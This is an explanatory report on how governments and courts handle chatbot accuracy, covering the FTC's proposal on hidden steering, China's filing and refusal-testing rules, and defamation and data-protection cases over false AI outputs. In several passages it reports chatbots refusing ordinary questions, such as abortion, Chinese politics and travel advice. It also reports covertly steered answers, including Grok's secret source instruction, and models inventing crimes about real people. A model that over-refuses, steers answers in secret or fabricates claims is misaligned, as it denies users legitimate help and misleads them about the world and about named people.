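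Secret steering is unlawful if it meets the FTC's ordinary test for deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The test requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and that is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decisions. The company's motive doesn't matter, and a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a "significant minority" of consumers.

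Disclosure can cure the deception, because a user who knows about the other objective no longer expects pure accuracy. Under the FTC's standard, a line in the terms of service isn't enough, nor is a single notice that later disappears into fine print. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the notice must become more visible and persistent the further a product departs from what users would otherwise assume.

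Federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that conflict with it. Finally, then, the FTC argues that a state can't require a company to deceive its customers, and names Colorado's AI law as one that might. In its view, a company could suppress an accurate result to avoid liability for unequal outcomes between protected groups, such as racial groups. The FTC argues that a company that did this without telling users would violate Section 5, and that complying with the state's law would be no defence.

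### An error, a refusal and a published policy

Gemini 3.6 Flash gave Pennsylvania voters a deadline for requesting postal ballots that was a week too late, which could have kept someone from voting. Under this test, the mistake alone would not count as deception, because the FTC excludes errors that result from technical limits. It would be unlawful for Google to advertise a level of accuracy it couldn't support, but that was already true before the test. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado for claiming that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the true figure was 53 percent.

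An accident and a design choice can produce the same wrong answer, so the FTC would need internal records to tell them apart. Even with those records, it would be unclear how to classify errors that began by accident but that the company chose to leave in. For example, a developer might discover that its model makes more mistakes about one party's claims and release it anyway because fixing it would cost too much.

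A general-purpose chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion, without explaining why, is closer to what the FTC has in mind. The FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, but neither exemption covers a conversation about abortion. The refusal could therefore count as undisclosed steering, but it is a weak case of deception because the user can see that the chatbot hasn't answered and can ask elsewhere. A reply that looks complete but deliberately leaves out one side's main argument would mislead people more. Expectations also depend on the product, since few customers would expect a bank's chatbot to debate abortion.

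A disclosed editorial policy should be lawful if users notice it. Suppose a developer has a rule that its chatbot uses the FBI's count for questions about crime. Disclosing the rule deep in a long model specification probably wouldn't satisfy the FTC, which wants a notice that will "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". But if the developer honestly believes that the FBI's count is the best answer, a notice that it had put something else ahead of accuracy would be false. Users would learn much more from the words "based on crimes recorded by police" next to the figure.

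### Why hidden steering could deserve a penalty

The FTC's concern is reasonable because people ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and the FTC cites a report that 91 percent of users don't check the answers. In the FTC's announcement (2026), its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked the public for experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a policy institute in Washington, argues more broadly in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a matter of consumer protection because Americans increasingly get information through them.

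In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, criticises much of the proposal but accepts its basic concern. He agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if a company has designed it to pursue goals they wouldn't reasonably expect. He also agrees that good motives don't excuse deception, that a hidden disclaimer doesn't cure it, and that the FTC should treat accidental errors differently from deliberate steering.

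Sayyed adds that the FTC should consider whether competition already limits the problem, since many chatbots are cheap, people use them often, and outsiders quickly compare them. But competition does little about a choice of source that users can't see, and Sayyed recognises that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others.

In February 2025, Grok was instructed to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which resembles the conduct the FTC describes. xAI blamed an employee, but if the company had approved the instruction and kept it secret while advertising a truth-seeking chatbot, the FTC would have had a plausible case. The FTC's theory could therefore protect users from right-leaning bias too, although the agency's examples concern only left-leaning bias.

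### Whether the First Amendment allows it

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that choosing which sources a chatbot relies on is an editorial decision. Its examples include OpenAI's instruction to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the government may not rebalance private speech because it thinks one side gets too much space. If choosing a fact anchor is an editorial decision, the FTC can't penalise a developer for choosing one that leans left, just as it couldn't penalise a newspaper for doing so.

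Sayyed is more cautious. *Moody* concerned social media feeds, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that AI might raise different questions because it may be unclear whether a human made the expressive choice. A developer that writes a rule about crime statistics has plainly made such a choice. If a preference emerges from millions of training examples without anyone intending it, the developer has a weaker claim to editorial protection, but it is also harder to argue that the developer steered the model.

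Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers implicitly promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few Americans would accept that as consumer protection. The comparison is a good argument against the broad promise that the FTC reads into marketing, but it doesn't rule out every possible case. If a newspaper advertised that it never let advertisers review its stories but secretly let them, the false claim would be about how it produced those stories. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, and a court could judge that claim without deciding whether any story was true.

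The FTC's examples are also a problem because they include "so-called 'equity'", historical injustices and left-wing ideology, while its exemptions cover safety refusals. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety refusal also turns a model away from what its user wanted, and says the FTC gives no deception analysis for treating the two differently. That slightly overstates the case, because the ACLU quotes the FTC's explanation that reasonable consumers don't expect clearly unprotected content. But the FTC has no evidence that users expect safety rules and not fairness rules. Without that evidence, a court could conclude that the FTC is using deception law to punish one political viewpoint.

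A government that judges accuracy also has to choose which sources to treat as authoritative, and it may choose bad ones. The three digital-rights groups compare two official sources on vaccines. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of others), and concluded that the best evidence shows vaccines don't cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". A purchasing official who relied on the CDC could mark a model down for giving the better-supported answer. The groups add that a future administration could use the same power over claims about climate science or American history, and promise to oppose that too.

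The three groups worry that the FTC could influence companies without ever bringing a case. An investigation is expensive, so a company may change its model to avoid one. Lawyers call such informal pressure jawboning. As evidence of favouritism, the groups note that the FTC took no action over Grok's outbursts in 2025, and that the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million soon after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The contract is weak evidence, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won contracts with the same limit that summer. The groups also cite Trump's order of February 2026 that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, when he called the company "radical left" and "woke". That dispute was about limits on military use, not the accuracy of Claude's answers. But companies have reason to take a vague FTC warning seriously after watching a president attack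 a rival for its supposed politics.

Courts may uphold disclosure rules even if they strike down accuracy rules. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can often require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. A system prompt might qualify because its text already exists. The three groups cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. A required statement that the company puts ideology ahead of accuracy would not qualify, because it would make the company accept the government's description of its choices. A law could also require developers to publish their existing rater guidelines, to cover preferences that a model learns from ratings, but companies would then raise the trade-secret objection.

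The government can require accuracy more directly when a company uses AI to make decisions about people. The ACLU distinguishes a chatbot's speech from conduct such as rejecting a tenant. In July 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the tenant-screening company RentGrow over inaccurate reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires such companies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and courts have repeatedly upheld the Act as a regulation of commercial speech. Accuracy is also easier to judge in these cases. Court records can usually show whether an applicant has a conviction, but a claim that violent crime rose can't be settled by any single record.

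### Whether the FTC has the power

Even a constitutional policy would need a basis in the FTC Act. Sayyed's main statutory objection is that the FTC has stretched its own 1983 policy on deception. Under that policy, the FTC can read an implied claim directly from an advertisement only if the claim is reasonably clear. Otherwise, it needs evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement. "Like an expert in your pocket", a slogan the FTC quotes, is closer to puffery, the legal term for boasts that nobody takes literally. The policy also calls for special care before the FTC assumes that an implied claim matters to consumers. Sayyed thinks consumers may well care whether a chatbot has a hidden agenda, but wants the FTC to prove this in each case.

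The attempt to override state law is the weakest part of the proposal, because the FTC's own remedy for deception is disclosure. If disclosure is enough, a company can adjust its system to satisfy Colorado's law and tell users it has done so. It would then comply with both laws, as Sayyed explains, so federal law wouldn't make it impossible to obey the state's. The FTC would have to show that a state law prevented the disclosure, and it hasn't named one that does.

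Colorado's law also has little to do with most chatbot answers. The legislature replaced the original version in May 2026, after xAI sued to block it and the Justice Department joined the case. From January 2027, the new version will cover automated tools that materially influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. It requires developers to document those tools, and companies that use them to notify the people affected. Its liability rules for discrimination build on existing state law. The law doesn't cover a chatbot that uses one crime series rather than another to answer a general question. It could cover a landlord's tool that used neighbourhood crime figures to reject tenants, but penalising an unlawful rejection would not suppress an accurate answer.

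The FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law but has many of the same concerns about the new version. The ACLU replies that consumers may reasonably expect a product to comply with the law, including the law against discrimination. If they do, a company that complies meets their expectations and has nothing unusual to disclose.

A policy statement can't override a state law, because it only explains how an agency intends to use powers it already has. The three digital-rights groups point to the Federal Communications Commission, which adopted a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and tried to enforce its principles in a 2008 order against Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the agency hadn't tied it to a duty that Congress had given it. The groups also note that Trump's December executive order calls for legislation to preempt state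 AI laws, which would be unnecessary if the FTC could preempt them alone. Moriarty finds that the FTC doesn't seriously argue for preemption, although he considers its theory of deception fairly aggressive.

A proposal without legal force can still change what companies do. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), which commented with eight other organisations, warns that businesses may weaken their protections against discrimination if obeying a state law could lead to an FTC investigation. Some supporters of lighter regulation also object. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that replacing many regulators with one solves nothing if the result still burdens innovation and expression.

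### What the FTC hasn't shown

The FTC offers little evidence for its account of what companies do. The Lawyers' Committee finds no documented case of a company deceiving users in order to comply with a state AI law, and points out that the only such law the FTC names isn't yet in force. According to Sayyed, the claim that developers train models to distort facts rests mainly on one Fox News report about remarks by an Anthropic employee. Audits have found partisan differences between chatbots, but they usually can't show that a developer chose them deliberately, which the FTC's theory requires.

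The evidence about consumers is also incomplete. If 91 percent of users don't check a chatbot's answers, they are relying on them, but as Sayyed observes, they might still expect the company to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC itself accepts that models often pursue several objectives and that users often expect this. The Lawyers' Committee cites surveys in which many Americans distrust AI, but someone can distrust a chatbot because it makes mistakes and still not know that its developer has told it to favour a source.

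A survey could measure what the marketing leads people to believe. Researchers could show 500 people an advertisement that promises accuracy and another 500 the same advertisement without the promise, then ask both groups whether the company ever puts another goal ahead of accuracy. If 40 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second answered "never", the promise would account for 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The FTC and the courts would still have to decide whether that was a significant minority. Each company would need its own survey, because companies make different promises, such as "safe, accurate, and secure" or "truth-seeking".

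Sayyed suggests that before the FTC finishes the policy, it use its power to order reports from companies. Those reports could show what developers tell their raters and how often they put another objective ahead of accuracy. He would also limit the policy to verifiable claims, such as claims that a system followed a stated rule, consulted the sources its developer named, or avoided data the developer promised not to use.

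## How do other governments decide what chatbots may state as fact?

The FTC would judge a chatbot by what its developer has led users to expect, whereas China's government sets its own requirements and developers must show that they meet them before release. China's rules for generative AI have been in force since August 2023. Digital Policy Alert's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists their stated aims as healthy development of the technology, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Article 4, which Pan and Xu (2026) quote in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It also prohibits content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, which can include true statements.

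### Filing before release

In China, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Applications that only call a model already on file go through a separate local registration.

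The CAC keeps checking chatbots after their release. In a campaign that began in April 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their blocking of political content.

Two state agencies set out the technical detail in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't binding in itself, but it is meant to support the filing process. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

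The standard affects a model's facts from the start by limiting which texts a developer may use. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the developer must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. The term covers 29 risks, from terrorism and privacy violations to harming the national image. If 6 of every 100 articles in a foreign newspaper were objectionable, the developer could not use the other 94 either. The developer must sample again after collection, and must combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data. Foreign data here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

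Raters must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws. A second person has to approve every label that they produce for safety training.

### One model against the thresholds

Developers test the finished model with three banks of questions, which they should update every month. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers 31 risks: the 29 above, plus gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in specialised services such as medical information. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The third bank stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything about China.

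The table applies the tests to a hypothetical model.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the listed risks, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 912, or 91.2%: pass |
| The same, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 926, or 92.6%: pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 288, or 96%: pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 18, or 6%: fail |

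The model fails because it refuses three questions too many. Suppose the developer retrains it to be less cautious, and it now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer. If it also refuses only 284 of the questions it should refuse, it scores 94.7 percent on those and fails by one question. The developer can make the test easier to pass by choosing uncontroversial questions for the third bank, since "When was the People's Republic founded?" counts as a history question.

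Developers must take technical measures to bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", but there is no general pass mark for accuracy. An ordinary chatbot could give the wrong dates for every dynasty and still pass all four tests, while an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 could count against it.

### What Chinese models refuse, and why

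Pan and Xu asked four models developed in China and five developed elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the other five refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Three of the Chinese models date from 2023, so these rates may not describe current products.

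Some answers were worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, when asked about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet lawfully but didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. But Chinese models differed from foreign ones less consistently in accuracy than in refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, while BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8 percent each, were within the 6 to 10 percent range of the foreign models in that comparison.

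These differences could come from the training text, since decades of censorship have removed much of this material from the Chinese web. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. Refusals fell, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes weak engineering an unlikely cause. But that result is weak evidence about the role of training text, because censorship has removed the most material on sensitive subjects. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 measures, refused least, but it was also developed at a university. Pan and Xu accept that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

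*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, a third set in China, a third in a foreign democracy and a third in an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. General caution can't explain why a model helps with a petition in Atlanta but refuses the same petition in Shanghai. The Chinese models also reacted more to organising than to criticism, and refused help with mobilising people even in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

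The same team's comparison between countries is much weaker. Chinese models were 18.4 percentage points more reluctant than the others on political requests, relative to other harmful requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four gave a gap at least as large, and the gap disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. Refusals also don't always mean censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates in Russian for the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, but cautions that some apparent refusals are only a model's statement that it doesn't know the politician.

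### State media in American models

Governments can also influence models they don't regulate. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the total but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents containing certain political keywords, the share rose to nearly 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

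Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes answers by giving Llama 2, a small open model, further training on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is a democracy and not an autocracy. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects and from similar dates had a smaller effect, so the official wording seems to matter as well as the topic.

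Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after both sets were translated into one language. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere, commercial models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. The cross-country result is a correlation, and a favourable answer isn't necessarily false.

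Together, these studies suggest that state media in the training text can make a model's tone more favourable, even in models built by American companies with no duty to the CAC. The refusals are more likely to come from deliberate post-training or filtering than from training text alone, because American models trained partly on the same web almost never refused Pan and Xu's questions.

Researchers could test this by comparing open Chinese models before and after post-training. The comparison wouldn't fully separate the effects of the state's rules from those of the training text, because the 5 percent rule determines which text developers use.

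### India and Turkey

Governments without special rules for chatbots can use older laws. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist, and was more guarded about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said the answer broke India's rules for online platforms and parts of its criminal code. Google said Gemini wasn't always reliable on political topics.

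On 1 March India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to users in the country. It also told them to label such models as fallible and to prevent bias or threats to election integrity. Lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to require permission, and investors and founders objected that the rule would hold back new companies. Two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labels.

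The government had a fair complaint about unequal treatment, which an auditor could have tested by asking Gemini the same question about a range of leaders. Its charge of illegality is harder to defend, because Gemini had made a claim about what experts said, which anyone could check without deciding whether Modi was a fascist. A rule requiring permission would also have let officials hold back a model because of an accurate answer about their own leader, weeks before a general election.

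Turkey's government went through the courts. On 9 July 2025, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts, an Ankara court ordered a block on content from Grok that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. The stated ground was public order. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts and called Turkey the first country to censor Grok.

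Many of the posts were vulgar abuse, so the order did little to settle any question of fact. The danger is the law behind the investigation, which makes insulting the president punishable by up to four years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021) that a conviction under that law had violated freedom of expression. A developer can easily avoid prosecution by stopping its chatbot from criticizing Erdoğan, even when the criticism is true.

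Human rights law offers a test for all these measures. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows governments to restrict speech for reasons such as national security, public order and other people's reputations, but only through clear laws and only as far as necessary. India and Turkey are parties to it, while China has signed but not ratified it. Parts of China's standard, such as those on privacy and incitement to terrorism, serve aims the covenant recognises. But its ban on "harming the national image" is too vague for a developer to know what it forbids, and it mainly protects the government from embarrassment.

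### Three chatbots on the Western Balkans

Governments also disagree about facts of statehood. *The Chatbot Version of Truth* (2025), a study by the Kosovo organisation Action for Democratic Society, tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Alice, a Russian chatbot, with 100 prompts about Kosovo, the Western Balkans and disputed territories such as Crimea. The researchers started a new chat for each prompt, checked the answers for accuracy and measured how similar their wording was. Mehmeti (2026), who led the research, writes in *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* that most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best and often gave very similar answers. Alice refused to answer, evaded questions and departed from the facts more often than the other two.

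DeepSeek's result departs from Chinese foreign policy, since China doesn't recognise Kosovo. Either the developer focused its training on subjects that concern China more directly, or the international text in DeepSeek's training data outweighed China's position.

The researchers also asked three of the questions, in English, from six Balkan countries. ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers changed little between countries. Alice answered in Russian in some countries, refused in others and sometimes mixed languages in one reply. Three questions are too few to show that location changes a chatbot's account of history, since answers also vary between runs. But that variation is unlikely to explain why Alice switched languages. Mehmeti does not claim that developers coordinated with governments.

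The accuracy scores depend on the answer key more for some questions than for others. International courts have ruled that the killings at Srebrenica in 1995 were genocide, so a chatbot that denies it is wrong whatever its user's nationality. The answer key matters more for "Is Kosovo an independent state?" Kosovo governs itself and about half the world's countries recognise it, but Serbia doesn't, so a Serbian team might have marked a plain "yes" as incomplete. An answer that reports who recognises Kosovo would be accurate in both Kosovo and Serbia.

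### When one country's rule changes answers elsewhere

*That Violates My Policies* (2025), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared AI laws in six jurisdictions. It rated China's laws the most restrictive of expression and those of the United States the most protective. A restrictive law's effect on people abroad depends largely on how a company complies with it.

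A platform can hide particular posts from users in one country without blocking them elsewhere. A company can also limit a filter that runs on its own servers to one country. Pan and Xu describe how Ernie Bot responded to certain prompts by suggesting a change of subject and then erasing the conversation. Such a filter would not apply to someone who downloaded a model and ran it elsewhere.

Restrictions that a developer trains into a model remain wherever people install it. China's standard encourages developers to build restrictions in this way, because its 90 percent test applies to the model's raw output, before any outside filter. Liu and colleagues also found the extra reluctance about China among open-weight models, which anyone can download, though that group had only two models, one of them Meta's. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall,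 it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A travel company in Spain that built its booking assistant on such a model could pass the refusal on to customers without knowing the reason for it.

Such a company can try to undo the restriction. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Retraining requires permission to modify the model, some money and a good idea of what it leaves out.

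A company may also adopt the same cautious policy in many countries. In March 2024, shortly after the dispute over Modi, Google said it was restricting Gemini's answers to election questions in India, and it applied similar limits in other countries that held elections that year. India's pressure can't be the whole reason, because Google had announced limits for the US election the previous December. Whatever the reason, voters in the other countries got the same refusal when they asked Gemini about a candidate.

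## What can people do when a model has the facts wrong?

Complaints about a model's facts may concern a false statement about a person or company, a false statement about the world, or a slanted choice of sources. The law mostly helps people and companies that a model has misdescribed. A man whom Gemini falsely describes as a murderer can often sue. A voter who thinks Gemini should have answered her question about a candidate can complain to Google, but she probably can't sue.

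| Complaint | Example | Who has a legal claim | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about a person | An invented conviction | That person, under defamation or data protection law | Damages, an order to stop, or a correction |
| False statement about a company | An invented scam | The company, under defamation or similar law | Damages or an order to stop |
| False statement about the world | A wrong ballot deadline | Usually nobody, unless someone relied on it and can prove a loss | Compensation, rarely |
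| Slanted choice of sources | Crime figures from the FBI alone | Almost nobody | Nothing directly, though a regulator may act on a wider risk |

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer because its website chatbot had wrongly described the refund rules for bereaved travellers. He had relied on the answer when he bought his tickets, so he could prove a loss of several hundred dollars. But someone who gets a wrong figure for the national crime rate can rarely prove any loss.

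A slanted choice of sources is even harder to challenge, because every figure in the answer may be correct. Even publishers, who have money at stake, have struggled to challenge AI summaries in court. The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews* reports that on 30 September 2026 a US judge rejected two suits accusing Google of making the companies accept AI summaries of their content in order to appear in its search results. The judge ruled only on competition law and left the wider problem to legislators.

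### Two publishers and an invented scam

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview above the results began with "Yes". It linked the publishing house behind the shop, and a related publisher, GeraMond, to subscription traps and to dubious companies they had no connection with. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it mentioned neither publisher.

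On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. Under German case law, search engines usually have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. Google argued that its overview deserved the same protection because it summarised other people's pages. The court disagreed because Google alone controlled the algorithms that produced the overview, which had its own wording and structure and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The court also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue over those claims.

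Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if readers could learn the truth from the article. They added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google says it designs overviews to "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but that did not happen in this case.

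As evidence, Google cited customers' complaints on review sites, some of which resembled claims in the overview. The court held that Google had made these claims its own by rewording them, and that it had to show they were probably true, which anonymous reviews weren't enough to do. The judges therefore rejected a source that Google's system had relied on for facts, a result few other complainants have achieved.

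The ruling has limits. The court refused to ban a claim that the publishing house worked with a particular debt collector. The claim wasn't damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false. The court also didn't decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. The order is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach but no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

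### The American cases

US courts have reached no comparable decision on whether a model's output is its developer's own speech.

| Case | Alleged false claim | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host faced an accusation of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | Settlement, August 2025 |
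| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A solar company settled a state case over deceptive sales | Pending in a Minnesota state court |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative is serving a life sentence | Judge let part of it proceed, September 2026 |

Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because the only person known to have read ChatGPT's false claim about him didn't believe it. That reader was a journalist who had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, distrusted the answer and soon found that it was false, as Bensinger recounts in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* The Georgia court also pointed to ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damage.

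Customers told Wolf River that they had cancelled contracts after reading on Google about a settlement that never happened. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because its organisers had read an AI Overview that falsely called him a sex offender, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. These cases weaken Google's argument, made to a federal judge in Illinois and reported in Mealey's *Google* (2026), that disclaimers keep ordinary users from taking its overviews as fact.

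In most of these suits, the plaintiffs allege that the model invented the falsehood. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (2026) contrasts this with "Garbage In, Garbage Out", where a summary repeats someone else's error. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), James Keene alleges that a Google overview attributed his supposed life sentence to Wikipedia, and that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If he is right, the reference to a trusted source made the falsehood more convincing.

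Public figures in the United States must also prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Developers seldom know what their models will generate, so plaintiffs rely on the warnings they sent. Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, first complained publicly to Google in December 2023. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawsuit lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, all after two further notices to Google's legal department. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports Google's reply that his claims mostly concern errors it dealt with in 2023, but the listed outputs are all from 2025.

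Still, a warning about one invented crime may not show that Google knew about the next one. Judge Meghan Adams hadn't seen the two later notices when she let *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* continue (Adams, 2026). Delaware's rules required her to accept Starbuck's allegations at this stage and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Google had also agreed, for this motion alone, to assume that a model's output can be defamatory.

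Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot itself, which he alleges admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 people and having a bias engineered by Google. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes the judge's view that it would be premature to rule out that the tool can examine its own programming. She was right to leave this for the evidence stage, but a model that produces false reports of convictions can also produce false audience figures. Google's logs and training records would be much better evidence.

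### Correcting a claim inside a model

People in the European Union can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. Companies must normally answer a request within a month and give reasons for any refusal. The two German publishers couldn't use the GDPR because it protects only human beings. Under the AI Act, they could only complain to a regulator, as LG München I observed.

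The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two GDPR complaints about ChatGPT. The first, in April 2024, was on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block information about the person more broadly. Austria's regulator passed the case to Ireland's, which was still handling it in March 2025. That month noyb filed the second complaint, in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had produced a false story for him that he had murdered two of his sons, mixed with his real home town and the correct number of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web search, but noyb objected that the false information might remain inside the model.

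Regulators disagree about whether people's data protection rights apply to a language model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so these rights apply to its inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, concluded later that year that the answer depends on the model, because personal data can be extracted from some models.

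A developer can't look up Holmen's entry and change it, because a model's associations are spread over many weights. Researchers have nevertheless found ways to edit single facts. In a simplified version of ROME, a method published in 2022, a grid of weights *W* turns an internal signal *k* for a name into a signal for what the model associates with it. To make the result a corrected signal *v*, the editor replaces *W* with

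*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ/(*k*ᵀ*k*).

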